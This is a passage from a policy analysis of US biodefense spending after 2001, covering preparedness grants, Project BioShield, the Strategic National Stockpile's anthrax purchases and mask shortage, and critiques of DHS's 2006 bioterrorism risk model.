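Budget tables rarely show this kind of displaced work. If an immunization nurse spends March screening smallpox volunteers, the department pays the same salary as before, but some children get their shots late. No one seems to have counted those children. The survey and the cases are good evidence that the campaign displaced other work, but they don't show how much illness resulted, and the agencies reporting the strain were also asking for more money.

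### Federal grants and state cuts

The main grant program, Public Health Emergency Preparedness, distributed $940 million in its first year. *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner, 2004) reports that the grant conditions included at least one epidemiologist for every metropolitan area of more than 500,000 people and round-the-clock communication among hospitals, health officials and police. Undark reports that the companion Hospital Preparedness Program began the following year with $515 million, but GAO records an earlier round of $125 million in 2002.

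By early 2020, the health department grants had fallen 30 percent from their peak, or about 50 percent after inflation. The hospital grants had fallen 50 percent, or about 65 percent after inflation. Edward Richards, a public health law expert at Louisiana State University, told Undark that departments had hired epidemiologists with the early money and laid them off when the grants ended.

Meanwhile, core budgets were shrinking because of federal cuts as well as the state cuts of the early 2000s. The president's budget proposal of early 2002 would have cut $57 million from CDC's chronic disease program and $10 million from infectious disease control. In a 2007 analysis, the health policy researcher Jeffrey Levi and colleagues found that CDC's spending on terrorism had grown almost tenfold since the attacks while its budget for core functions had fallen.

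It is hard to say how much of this was crowding out. An official in Ohio told Markowitz and Rosner that the health department could sometimes rehire people it had laid off by paying them from the bioterrorism grant. This kept experienced staff in public health, but part of the grant then replaced state spending instead of adding to it. In August 2001, New Jersey officials had hoped for money to treat 40,000 more people for drug and alcohol problems, but "no one heard that after 9/11," said George DiFerdinando, the state's deputy health commissioner. He blamed the state budget crisis, bioterrorism and smallpox. The recession would probably have hurt the treatment plan anyway, but new federal money for a different problem made the plan harder to argue for.

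### The case that preparedness harmed public health

In *Bioterrorism Preparedness*, the physicians and public health researchers Sidel, Gould and Cohen (2002) warned that the new programs could undermine the prevention of more significant threats, including emerging infections and pollution. Two years later, in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004) concluded that this had happened, and argued that the programs had contributed to death and illness and had wasted public health resources "without evidence of benefit". They gave three main reasons. The smallpox vaccine had killed and injured people, though there was no clear evidence that anyone faced a threat of smallpox. The anthrax in the 2001 letters had links to secret American military laboratories, so the attacks might not have happened without those laboratories. And the continuing expansion of preparedness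 would squander more public health resources.

The survey of local agencies supports their argument about wasted resources, at least for the smallpox campaign. Their claim that the vaccine caused several deaths goes beyond the evidence. The civilian heart attacks were no more frequent than expected, and the clearest candidate for a vaccine death is a 22-year-old military reservist. Two independent panels found that several vaccinations may have triggered that death. Their position on anthrax looks better in hindsight, since the FBI later named an Army biodefense scientist as the sender, but that is an argument against military research on dangerous agents and has little to do with whether Colorado should have used a federal grant to hire epidemiologists.

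Colorado hired 14 of them. Many of the state officials Markowitz and Rosner interviewed described similar gains. North Dakota had one epidemiologist in each of six regional offices and added two more. Texas went from eight laboratories working office hours to ten that could test at any time of day. Kentucky set up round-the-clock contact with every health department in the state. These were basic improvements. In a CDC test shortly before the attacks, only 35 percent of emails to local health departments had arrived.

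The people who reported these gains were often running the programs, and they described staff and equipment rather than illness prevented. But some of them reported drawbacks as well as gains. Dennis Perrotta, the state epidemiologist of Texas, said that the bioterrorism grants and smallpox took up 90 percent of his time. He also said that the money was building a disease-tracking system he had "only dreamed about", and that the new response teams worked on other public health problems too.

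Hospitals made less progress on expensive preparations. In *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, Bennett (2006) surveyed acute care hospitals in Mississippi and found that 89 percent had written plans and 89 percent had trained staff. But 60 percent could not expand their beds, staff and supplies for a surge of patients, and 92 percent lacked laboratory services that could identify a chemical or biological weapon.

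In *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19*, Sharfstein and Lurie (2023) argued that policymakers had assumed, without checking, that health departments already had the staff, laboratories and data systems that any emergency plan relies on. They rejected the view that paying for preparedness had directly harmed public health. A preparedness office might have a closet full of expensive new computers while the rest of the department went through another year of cuts. During the 2014 Ebola scare, many departments could not quickly isolate suspected cases and trace their contacts, despite more than a decade of plans and drills.

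This is a fair account of the grants, which mostly added to what health departments could do, but it fits the smallpox campaign less well. The federal government gave departments a large task without new money at the start, much as it had when it told NIAID to buy anthrax vaccine, and departments postponed other services to carry it out.

### Money for one scenario and money for any outbreak

A bioterrorism grant can still pay for work that applies to other threats. An epidemiologist who tracks anthrax can also track syphilis, and Texas used its new capacity against West Nile virus. Vaccinating a nurse against smallpox has far fewer other uses. The smallpox campaign had one unexpected benefit in 2003, when monkeypox, a related virus, spread from pet prairie dogs to people in six Midwestern states. Trained staff and vaccine were ready, and 30 people received the vaccine. But CDC did not learn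 of the outbreak for 13 days, because local experts had been trying to identify the disease themselves. In that case, faster reporting, which helps against any infection, might have been worth more than thousands of extra smallpox vaccinations.

The rules attached to a grant also affect what a department can do with it. David Rosner told Undark that health officials had hoped to use the money to repair their general systems, but federal officials often insisted on purchases specific to bioterrorism. CDC's order to redirect existing grants to smallpox similarly took money away from wider preparations that states had already planned.

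Looser rules can also move money away from ordinary disease. During the anthrax scare, HHS let New Jersey use funds from other programs, such as tuberculosis control, for the emergency. A legislature can also more easily substitute unrestricted grants for its own spending. A funder that wants to add laboratories or epidemiologists could let a department use them for any outbreak while requiring the state to maintain its own budget.

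## Project BioShield and the national stockpile

A dose of anthrax vaccine expires after a few years and, unlike an epidemiologist's time, can't be switched to another disease. The government has still spent a large part of its biodefense money on products like this. It keeps them in the Strategic National Stockpile, whose warehouses supply states when local stocks run out. The stockpile began in 1999 with a budget of $51 million, and Congress gave it $645 million in 2002. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield to fill it with products that no company yet made.

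### How the government bought a countermeasure

Drug companies had told Congress they saw little reason to spend heavily on treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. BioShield offered them a guaranteed sale, and Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013 so that companies would not have to depend on each year's budget.

Before any purchase, DHS judged whether a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent was a "material threat" to national security. According to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), DHS had made that finding for 13 agents by 2007. The finding made products against an agent eligible for BioShield money, but it did not rank the agents or require a purchase. HHS then estimated how an attack would affect public health and decided which products the country needed and in what quantity. If both departments recommended a purchase and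 the White House approved it, HHS signed a contract for a fixed number of doses at a fixed price. It could sign up to eight years before it expected the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to license the product, a limit Congress later raised to ten.

The contract assured a company of a buyer if it developed the vaccine, but the company still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail. Under the original law, HHS could pay only after the company had delivered a substantial part of the order.

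Products in the stockpile expire, so HHS has to plan to replace them. The anthrax vaccine now lasts four years and the smallpox pill seven. Gottron (2010), in *Project BioShield*, a report for Congress, notes that HHS had to buy 29 million doses of anthrax vaccine to keep at least 10 million on hand from 2006 to 2011. After the FDA approves a product, the cost of replacing it usually moves from BioShield to the stockpile's own annual budget, so a BioShield contract creates a cost that the stockpile has to cover for as long as the government wants to keep the product.

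### What the first ten years bought

HHS spent about $3.3 billion of the original fund. The table follows the tally in the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), except that the number of immune globulin doses comes from Gottron. The last row is the remainder.

| Product | Company | Doses | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New anthrax vaccine (canceled) | VaxGen | 75 million ordered, none delivered | 878 |
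| Licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax | Emergent BioSolutions | 29 million | 700 |
| Raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment | Human Genome Sciences, GlaxoSmithKline | 125,000 | 530 |
| Anthrax immune globulin, a treatment | Cangene | at least 10,000 | 224 |
| Newer smallpox vaccine | Bavarian Nordic | 24 million | 652 |
| Arestvyr (tecovirimat), a smallpox drug | SIGA Technologies | 1.7 million | 433 |
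| Botulism antitoxin | Cangene | 200,000 | 476 |
| Products for radiation and nerve agents | several | | about 294 |

Excluding the canceled contract, 77 percent of the money went to anthrax and smallpox. The newer smallpox vaccine is for people whose medical conditions rule out the older one. Hospitals had worried about this group during the 2003 vaccination campaign.

The VaxGen contract was the first and largest. BioThrax required six doses over 18 months, and NIAID wanted a vaccine that needed no more than three. It paid two companies, VaxGen and Avecia, to develop candidates in case one failed. In November 2004, HHS ordered 75 million doses from VaxGen, with the first 25 million due within two years. VaxGen was still at least a year from finishing its mid-stage trials.

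GAO later asked both sides how likely they had thought success was. An HHS official said 80 to 90 percent, and a VaxGen official said the company had put it at 10 to 15 percent. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage has about a 30 percent chance. HHS had no objective method for judging how mature the product was, and its officials said they had felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming.

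VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left at a critical stage. The vaccine was unstable in storage, so the FDA blocked the next trial. HHS canceled the contract on December 19, 2006. President Bush signed a law to revive BioShield the same day (CIDRAP News, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006). The law let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value as a company passed development milestones. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS office that pays directly for late-stage development.

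VaxGen's failure cost HHS only about $1.5 million, for security upgrades, because HHS had agreed to pay on delivery. The country also lost a vaccine that might have competed with BioThrax. But paying only on delivery had left VaxGen with few ways to raise money when its vaccine ran into trouble. The 2006 law dealt with this by moving some of the risk to taxpayers, who now pay for part of the work even if the product fails.

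HHS had already begun buying BioThrax as a stopgap. It acquired 10 million doses by 2006 and ordered another 18.75 million in 2007 for $400 million. Defense Daily reported that Emergent would receive an extra $34 million if the FDA extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four. That was probably a good deal for the government. With a constant stock of 10 million doses, the extra year would cut replacements from about 3.3 million doses a year to 2.5 million, saving roughly $18 million a year at the contract price. In 2008 HHS bought 14.5 million more doses for $405 million, this time with money from outside BioShield.

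### The masks that HHS did not replace

In 2009 the stockpile sent N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter airborne particles, to health workers during an influenza pandemic. HHS did not replenish the supply. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020), citing the Washington Post, says officials had an annual budget of about $600 million and considered lifesaving drugs and equipment more urgent.

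HHS spent about $4.8 billion on stockpile products from fiscal year 2015 to 2021, excluding Covid-19 relief money, according to GAO. Nearly $3.5 billion of that, or about three-quarters, went to products against anthrax and smallpox. About $6 million, or 0.1 percent, went to personal protective equipment, which includes masks, gloves and gowns. In December 2019 the stockpile had 12.6 million N95 masks. HHS later decided that the stockpile needed 300 million for 90 days of a pandemic. At that rate, the 2019 supply would have lasted less than four days.

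In a pandemic, every hospital orders masks at once and the ordinary suppliers run out. There was still a reasonable argument for putting masks last, because hospitals can normally buy N95s from those suppliers, whereas only the government keeps smallpox vaccine for the whole country. But at an assumed price of $1 each, 100 million N95s would have cost only about 2 percent of what HHS spent on stockpile products in those seven years.

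The stockpile was short of other supplies too. GAO found that by July 2021 it still lacked the recommended quantity of most products, and one official said that meeting every target would cost billions of dollars more a year. Kuiken and Gottron (2023), in *The Strategic National Stockpile*, doubt that restocking to earlier levels would have been enough for Covid-19, because HHS had never planned to supply the whole country through a long emergency. More masks would have given hospitals some time while manufacturers increased production.

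Howard Koh, a former senior federal health official, told Undark in 2020 that he did not want to be a "Monday morning quarterback" about whether bioterrorism had received too much money compared with natural pandemics. His caution is fair when applied to the overall balance, since nobody in 2010 knew which threat would come first. But it is a weaker defense of the decision on masks, because the 2009 pandemic had just shown that the country would need them. The New York Times found that the government had approved a plan in 2015 to buy tens of millions of N95s. After that, the money repeatedly went to other priorities instead.

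### Why the anthrax purchases continued

Anthrax vaccine had an advantage over masks because the government was almost its only customer. If HHS stopped buying, the manufacturer might close the production line, leaving the country with no source in an emergency. A 2016 government review of the stockpile named five products that HHS should prioritize to keep them in production. Four of these, for anthrax and smallpox, came from one manufacturer. GAO found that HHS spent $1.7 billion on those four from 2015 to 2021, more than a third of its stockpile purchases.

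A 2021 New York Times investigation found a higher figure. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*, Emergent's anthrax vaccines alone had taken nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget over the previous decade. The two figures are hard to compare because GAO's total covers different years and includes BioShield and emergency Ebola money as well as the stockpile's own budget.

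Replacing expired products also strained the budget. In 2019 HHS projected that it would spend $1.04 billion on anthrax and smallpox countermeasures in fiscal year 2022. Congress gave the entire stockpile $845 million that year, although BioShield had a separate $770 million. HHS also estimated that the stockpile would need $1.8 billion in 2022 to maintain its existing products and take over every product BARDA had helped develop. Staff told GAO that replacing old stock left little money for anything new.

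HHS could have reduced some of this cost. In 2007 GAO warned that more than $100 million worth of BioThrax a year could expire unused. It proposed a single stock shared with the military, which vaccinates troops and could use the oldest doses first. The departments later set up a sharing arrangement. But sharing only helps when a product has a large regular user, and smallpox vaccine has none. N95s should be among the easiest products to rotate, since hospitals use them every day, but officials told GAO that the law did not allow the stockpile to sell goods before they expired.

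Habit also influenced stockpile purchases. Before 2017, experts from several agencies ranked products each year on five criteria, including whether a product could be used against more than one threat. HHS then reorganized the group and left nobody in charge of the reviews, so it completed none for three years. Staff relied mainly on the 2016 recommendations and concentrated on replacing priority items that were about to expire.

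The Times investigation also described aggressive lobbying and, drawing on documents and interviews, reported that Emergent had outmaneuvered companies working on a better and cheaper anthrax vaccine. Former health officials told the newspaper that preparations for an outbreak like Covid-19 almost always came second to Emergent's products. HHS's own reviews had proposed holding less anthrax vaccine to stay within budget, though HHS said this meant accepting more risk. Yet *U.S. federal agencies pledge up to $1.1B* (Fitzhugh, 2016) reported that in December 2016 Emergent had federal support for up to $1.1 billion in further purchases.

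It is hard to tell how much of this spending the lobbying caused. The government had one supplier and a vaccine that expires, so it would have had reasons to keep buying even without lobbying. Still, no company had as much to gain from lobbying for N95s as Emergent had from lobbying for its vaccine. Mask makers can survive without the stockpile because they also sell to hospitals, builders and many other customers, so Emergent had far more to lose from a change in federal priorities.

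This advantage is not limited to biodefense. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* (Elbe, 2014) argues that companies with a new drug try to persuade governments to buy large amounts of it, and that citizens expect access to the latest treatments. Its main example is Tamiflu, an influenza drug. By 2009, 95 governments had reportedly bought or ordered stocks of antiviral drugs, and Britain had planned for enough to cover 80 percent of its population. Spending on a natural disease can therefore have strong commercial support if a company owns a drug for it.

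### The case for buying products that have no market

*Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats* (Ravi and Adalja, 2017) gives the main defense of these purchases. Developing a licensed countermeasure can take a decade or longer and cost close to a billion dollars, and most products against the highest-priority biological threats have no viable commercial market. Companies would therefore be unlikely to make them without federal money.

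This is a strong reason for the government to pay for a smallpox vaccine, but HHS cannot work out from it how many doses to buy or how much anthrax vaccine is worth giving up for masks. BioShield's rules also pushed spending toward products that work against a single threat. The law requires HHS to consider, before buying a product, whether it has another commercial market, and a drug that works against many infections is more likely to have one. Gottron reports that many experts thought such drugs would be the most valuable additions to the stockpile, but that every BioShield contract up to 2010 was for a specific threat.

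Defenders can also point to products that later helped against natural outbreaks. When mpox (then called monkeypox) spread in 2022, HHS sent out smallpox vaccine from the stockpile. The FDA had licensed the newer smallpox vaccine against both diseases in 2019. Few critics of smallpox spending in 2003 would have expected that use, although an mpox outbreak that year was an early sign of it.

The smallpox drug, tecovirimat, did much worse. The FDA had approved it based on animal studies and safety tests in healthy people, because researchers cannot run a trial against an eradicated disease. They were later able to test it on patients with mpox, which is caused by a related virus. NIH announced in August 2024 that, in a trial of 597 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, patients who took tecovirimat did not recover from their skin lesions faster than those who took a placebo. About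 1.7 percent of the participants died, compared with at least 3.6 percent of mpox patients in the country generally, but the rate was low in both groups, so good hospital care is the likelier explanation.

NIH's second trial tested tecovirimat against the milder strain behind the 2022 outbreak. An interim analysis in December 2024 found that the drug neither healed lesions faster nor reduced pain, so NIH stopped enrolling patients. Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox, especially if doctors gave it very early. But the trials weaken the argument that the government's $433 million purchase also protected people against mpox.

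The Ebola vaccine is a better example. DHS had listed Ebola as a material threat years before the large West African outbreak of 2014. Once the outbreak began, federal agencies quickly organized the development and testing of vaccines and treatments. Health workers later gave an Ebola vaccine to more than 300,000 people during the 2018–2020 outbreak in eastern Congo, and the US stockpile now holds one that BARDA supported. These results were not due to biodefense spending alone, because much of the money came from emergency funds that Congress approved after the West African outbreak had begun. From 2015 to 2021, HHS used $477 million of Ebola relief money to buy products for the stockpile.

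One of the most widely useful parts of the BioShield Act lets HHS authorize unapproved medical products, or new uses of approved ones, in an emergency. HHS used this power in 2009 for N95 respirators, influenza tests and antiviral drugs for young children, and later for Covid-19 vaccines. An emergency procedure like this requires no purchase, works for almost any disease, and does not expire as stockpiled products can.

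### Moving money out of the fund

Congress had promised companies ten years of secure funding, but it removed $2.291 billion, or 41 percent of the original amount, from the BioShield fund before the ten years were over. The Congressional Research Service records where the money went.

| Use of the money removed, 2004–2013 | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage development of countermeasures at BARDA | 1,825 | 80% |
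| Basic research at NIAID | 304 | 13% |
| Pandemic influenza | 137 | 6% |
| Canceled outright | 25 | 1% |

Most of this money stayed within biodefense. Congress moved it from purchases to development because HHS had found few products ready to buy. Only the $137 million for influenza clearly went to a different threat.

President Obama tried to move more BioShield money in June 2009, when he asked Congress to let HHS spend it on influenza countermeasures. Former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, who led a commission on weapons of mass destruction, wrote that this would leave the nation "less, not more, prepared." Congress refused. There was a case for the request, since a pandemic was already spreading and the fund held more money than HHS was managing to spend. But Graham and Talent had a point about incentives, because companies will have less reason to trust a guaranteed fund if Congress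 uses it for whatever emergency comes next.

The largest attempted cut came a year later, on July 1, 2010, when the House passed a spending bill that would have canceled a combined $2 billion in BioShield and pandemic influenza money. HHS and the White House budget office would have chosen how much to take from each. If they had taken it all from BioShield, HHS would have had about $150 million a year left for purchases until 2013.

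The best argument for the cut was that HHS could not spend the money fast enough. Congress had expected HHS to commit about $560 million a year, but the average had been $325 million. Even after the earlier transfers, HHS would have needed to commit more than $800 million a year to use up the fund before it expired. George Smith of GlobalSecurity.org, whom the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, objected that the country needed antibiotics for ordinary bacterial infections far more than anything BioShield could supply.

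Graham called the cut "an extremely negative development" for natural outbreaks as well as bioterrorism. Industry representatives had already warned that taking money from the fund made it harder for companies to raise capital for long projects. Gottron adds that transferring money to BARDA could partly offset this, since companies would then need to raise less. The bill instead canceled the money without giving it to another health program, so it would neither have reduced what companies needed to raise nor paid for Smith's antibiotics.

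The $2 billion cut does not appear among the reductions Congress enacted. After the advance fund ran out, Congress paid for BioShield one year at a time, starting with $255 million in 2014 and reaching $820 million in 2023. By then the program had added 25 products to the stockpile, according to Kuiken and Gottron. Companies evidently kept working with the government after it weakened the ten-year guarantee. They may have done so partly because BARDA was now sharing their development costs, largely with money Congress had taken from the advance fund.

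## Ranking biological threats when there is almost no record of attacks

DHS's material threat findings did not rank the agents, so it built a computer model, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, to rank them. It finished the first version in 2006, after the government had spent several years buying countermeasures.

GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999) found that nobody had done a national risk assessment of chemical and biological terrorism. GAO therefore questioned whether HHS was stockpiling the right items in the right quantities. CDC put agents in priority order, as *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes. Its Category A contained agents that spread easily, kill a large share of their victims and could cause panic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008)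 cites this list as an example of planning around what a weapon could do, with little attention to actual adversaries' abilities or aims. It calls the approach understandable because there was so little intelligence to use. The DHS model was supposed to account for attackers' abilities and aims as well.

### How the 2006 model worked

DHS classified the results, but the National Research Council explained the method in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008). The model was an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each step into the possible next events, with a probability on each branch. Engineers use event trees to study nuclear reactor accidents.

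DHS's tree had 17 steps. Twelve were decisions by the attackers, such as how often to attack, which of 28 agents to use, and how to acquire, grow, dry and transport it. They could choose among eight kinds of target, including large open buildings, the food supply and people who open letters. The other five steps were chances for the authorities to stop the plot or detect the release. DHS multiplied the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that scenario.

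Experts, most of whom worked for the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, supplied the probabilities. They gave a range for each branch, and the computer ran 500 versions of each agent's tree using values from those ranges. The Council's committee showed that using only the average for each branch would have produced the same overall distribution of deaths with much less computing.

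A second set of models estimated how many people each attack would kill. They multiplied the amount of agent the attackers were trying to make by five factors for production, processing, storage and so on. According to DHS (2008), further models simulated how the agent would move through a building, through outdoor air in different weather, or through food and water. For six contagious agents, DHS also simulated transmission from person to person. For a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more.

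DHS then calculated each agent's share of the total risk:

*agent's share = (probability that attackers choose it × expected deaths if they do) ÷ (the same product, summed over all 28 agents)*

The first term, the chance that attackers select an agent, is largely a judgment about people who have rarely or never carried out such an attack. Suppose experts give one agent a 40 percent chance of selection and expect it to kill 10,000 people, while a second has a 5 percent chance and would kill 60,000. Multiplying chance by deaths gives scores of 4,000 and 3,000. If the experts raise the second agent's chance to 10 percent, its score rises to 6,000 and it ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about either disease. Expert forecasts of catastrophic AI failures have the same weakness.

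In the 2006 assessment, the three agents that experts considered most likely to be chosen had a combined selection probability of about 80 percent. *Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn, 2008), a memo for the committee by an emeritus professor of operations research, noted that these selection probabilities strongly influenced the final charts. DHS had asked experts about the "known preferences of terrorists" and then adjusted their answers for each agent's lethality and other properties. An expert who had already considered lethality could not tell what number to give.

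### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council committee, whose review DHS had requested, concluded unanimously that the government should not base decisions on the model until DHS had corrected it. Some of the faults were easy to fix, such as a formula that estimated how many attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack has a 90 percent chance of success, the correct average is 10 attacks, but DHS's formula gave 1.25. DHS admitted to only one mathematical mistake in the assessment. It said the mistake had not affected the results and that it had already corrected it for 2008.

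The committee also objected to reporting each agent's risk only as a share of the total. If the country installed cheap detectors everywhere and cut deaths from every kind of biological attack by two-thirds, each agent's share would stay the same. DHS replied that officials at the White House and in its own department had wanted relative risk, and that it could easily remove the conversion to shares. Relative figures were adequate for comparing anthrax with plague, but they could not help anyone decide whether to spend $1 billion or $10 billion on biodefense.

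The most important criticism was that DHS had entered attackers' choices into its model as fixed probabilities. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Research Council committee argued that the analysis should produce those choices instead. Unlike a storm, a terrorist may respond to one city's defenses by choosing another city. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the model would still give attackers the same chance of choosing it.

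An example shows why this matters for spending. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people at a stadium or 800 in a subway station. Analysts think an attacker has a 60 percent chance of choosing the stadium and a 40 percent chance of choosing the subway. The city can afford only one of three measures: protecting the stadium, protecting the subway station, or stocking a treatment. Protecting a site cuts deaths there by 90 percent, while the treatment cuts deaths by 30 percent at either site.

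| Measure | Expected deaths if the 60/40 odds stay fixed | Deaths if the attacker sees the defenses and picks the deadlier target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 1,000 |
| Protect the stadium | 380 | 800 |
| Protect the subway | 632 | 1,000 |
| Stock the treatment | 644 | 700 |

The treatment is the best purchase, because once the city protects the stadium, the attacker moves to the subway and kills 800 people. With fixed odds, protecting the stadium looks by far the best choice and the treatment looks the worst. Similarly, a stockpile of anthrax vaccine may lead a capable group to use another agent. All-hazards work therefore gains value against an attacker who adapts. It gains less if switching is hard, as it would be for a group that has spent years learning to grow anthrax and has no access to smallpox.

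The committee offered three ways to model such an attacker. One has three stages: the government chooses its defenses, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The best set of defenses is the one that solves

*min over defenses [ max over attacks ( damage − best available mitigation ) ]*

within the government's budget. The committee called this a very conservative approach, because it prepares for the worst attack that an enemy could carry out.

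DHS thought it was unrealistic to expect terrorists to know which attack would kill the most people, since even the US government, after years of work on computer models, could not always predict this. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believed about the consequences, which DHS did not have. DHS also said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and abilities when they estimated the probabilities.

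DHS was right that few attackers could find the worst option, but its reply does not justify using fixed probabilities. An analyst may judge well what a group would do against today's defenses, but that judgment will be out of date once the government builds new ones. To compare two possible purchases, DHS would have to ask the analysts for new estimates for each.

The committee also said that DHS's model of disease spread was too detailed for the available data. DHS replied that the committee had reviewed a proposal for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment had used this type of model for only the six contagious agents. If so, the criticism applies mainly to the later assessment.

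### Klotz's combined assessment

Even a perfect DHS model would have compared biological attacks only with one another. *Casting a Wider Net for Countermeasure R&D Funding Decisions* (Klotz, 2008) proposed a combined assessment that would rank these attacks alongside pandemic influenza and everyday infections. Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, made a simplified version to show how it might work.

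In fiscal year 2006, NIH spent $1.77 billion on biodefense research and $3.1 billion on all other infectious diseases except HIV/AIDS. Those other diseases killed about 160,000 Americans a year. For biodefense to receive the same amount per expected death, attacks would have to kill an average of about 91,000 Americans a year. To reach that average, an attack with a 1 percent annual chance would have to kill about nine million people. Klotz concluded that there was probably a real imbalance, though he called his assessment only a "first word."

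Pandemic influenza would be hard to place in such a ranking, even though it has a much fuller record than bioterrorism. *Influenza Pandemic Preparedness* (Gensheimer, Meltzer and colleagues, 2003) cites an estimate that the next pandemic would kill 89,000 to 207,000 Americans, at least as many as in many published scenarios for a biological attack. At three pandemics a century, that averages about 2,700 to 6,200 deaths a year. Fan, Jamison and Summers give more weight to very severe pandemics, and their worldwide estimate would imply about 30,000 American deaths a year if deaths were proportional to each country's population. Everyday infections would rank above pandemic influenza on either estimate, but the figure for pandemic influenza could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

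Klotz wanted to move research away from what he called the "one bug, one drug" strategy and toward drugs that work against many infections, which would help with both everyday disease and biodefense. He also wanted the assessment to include indirect harms, such as public fear, the loss of new money for public health, and accidents in biodefense laboratories. He accepted that some of the numbers would be guesses, but writing them down would at least let people see whether they disagreed about the probability of an attack, its size, or the value of the research.

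### The case for putting attacks first

Gerald Epstein of the Center for Strategic and International Studies replied to Klotz in the same journal that "security entails more than public health". An enemy with a biological weapon might limit what the United States was willing to do abroad even if the weapon killed no one, and a count of deaths would not measure that effect.

In a review of *Breeding Bio Insecurity*, a book by Klotz and the journalist Edward Sylvester, Epstein (2010) also argued that the lack of past attacks offers little reassurance. Biological technology is becoming more powerful and easier to use, and more people know how to work with it. Building a nuclear weapon requires industrial facilities, but Epstein saw no comparable barrier for biological weapons. Some terrorist groups had tried to get them and had said they wanted to kill large numbers of people.

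Countermeasures also take years to develop. Before the anthrax letters, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, wrote in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999) that once the government learned of a specific threat, it would be too late to do the research, buy the medicines or train local officials.

These are good reasons not to treat the number of past attacks as a forecast. They don't answer Klotz's comparison, which shows how large the future threat would have to be for spending to match expected deaths, regardless of past frequency. Defenders of the budget could argue that the threat is that large, that biodefense research prevents more deaths per dollar, or that security has a value beyond the lives saved. Epstein made the last argument but did not quantify that value.

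Officials could not put a number on the threat. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), Alan Pearson, who directed the center's biological weapons program, noted that security experts now spoke of a "thin line of ignorance" that terrorists would inevitably cross with time. Because that prediction had no date, it can't be used to estimate the yearly probability of an attack, which is needed to compare the threat with influenza.

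Defenders also pointed out that work on natural disease has other sources of money. Epstein agreed with NIAID that the biodefense money was an addition to the NIH budget. Treatments for common infections have commercial buyers, which most biodefense products lack. That argument is weaker for natural diseases whose victims cannot pay for treatment.

### What a ranking can support

A threat ranking can still sort agents into rough groups and show where better information would help. DHS's assessment identified large gaps in knowledge about what terrorists wanted, how well the country would detect and respond to an attack, and how the agents behaved. DHS also ran a simpler scoring method alongside the event tree, and the two agreed on 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking did not depend entirely on the event tree, although both methods could share mistaken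 assumptions about attackers.

Dividing a budget in proportion to these shares of risk would be a mistake. The committee thought the rankings were probably skewed by an amount nobody could measure. Even accurate shares would not show how much good additional spending on each agent would do. When DHS ranked agents for countermeasure development, it did not consider how close researchers were to a breakthrough on each one. An agent that accounts for 20 percent of the risk may warrant no additional spending if a good vaccine already exists or if scientists have no promising idea for making one.

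Ranking agents one at a time can also hide the value of all-hazards work. Washburn noted that most contagious diseases ranked low individually, which made measures effective against all of them look less attractive. Suppose five such diseases each account for 4 percent of the risk. A measure that halves the deaths from all five removes 10 percent of the total risk, while a drug that halves the deaths from one agent that accounts for 15 percent removes 7.5 percent. *Consequences of Pathogen Lists* (Brett-Major, Racine and Kobinger, 2019) makes a related point about research funding. Lists help agencies develop a particular drug or vaccine, but the paper recommends parallel programs, independent of any list, to prevent and limit outbreaks.

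### What later assessments changed

In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it found credible. It had already made several changes for the 2008 assessment and budgeted for work on attackers' decisions the following year. But the 2008 assessment still reported relative risk.

Officials did not always use the results. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) covers more than 20 assessments, on which DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004. DHS used them directly in only two of its 12 response plans for such attacks and indirectly in another seven. DHS and HHS also coordinated poorly. HHS officials had wanted a larger part in assessing individual agents, according to GAO's *National Preparedness*, and in late 2012 the two departments signed written procedures for those assessments.

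The larger change was to include natural outbreaks. Sharfstein and Lurie recount that the 2006 law creating BARDA already covered both natural and deliberate threats. *A Framework for Assessing Viral Pathogens* sets out a method for BARDA's work on emerging diseases, and analysts can update the method after a new outbreak.

By July 2026, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Multiyear Budget* (2026) covered accidents and a wider range of new natural pathogens as well as deliberate attacks. This is closer to what Klotz proposed, but the budget includes only threats that could affect national security. Most of the 160,000 yearly deaths in his comparison came from ordinary infections, which would still need a separate budget.

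## Covid-19 as a test of preparedness spending

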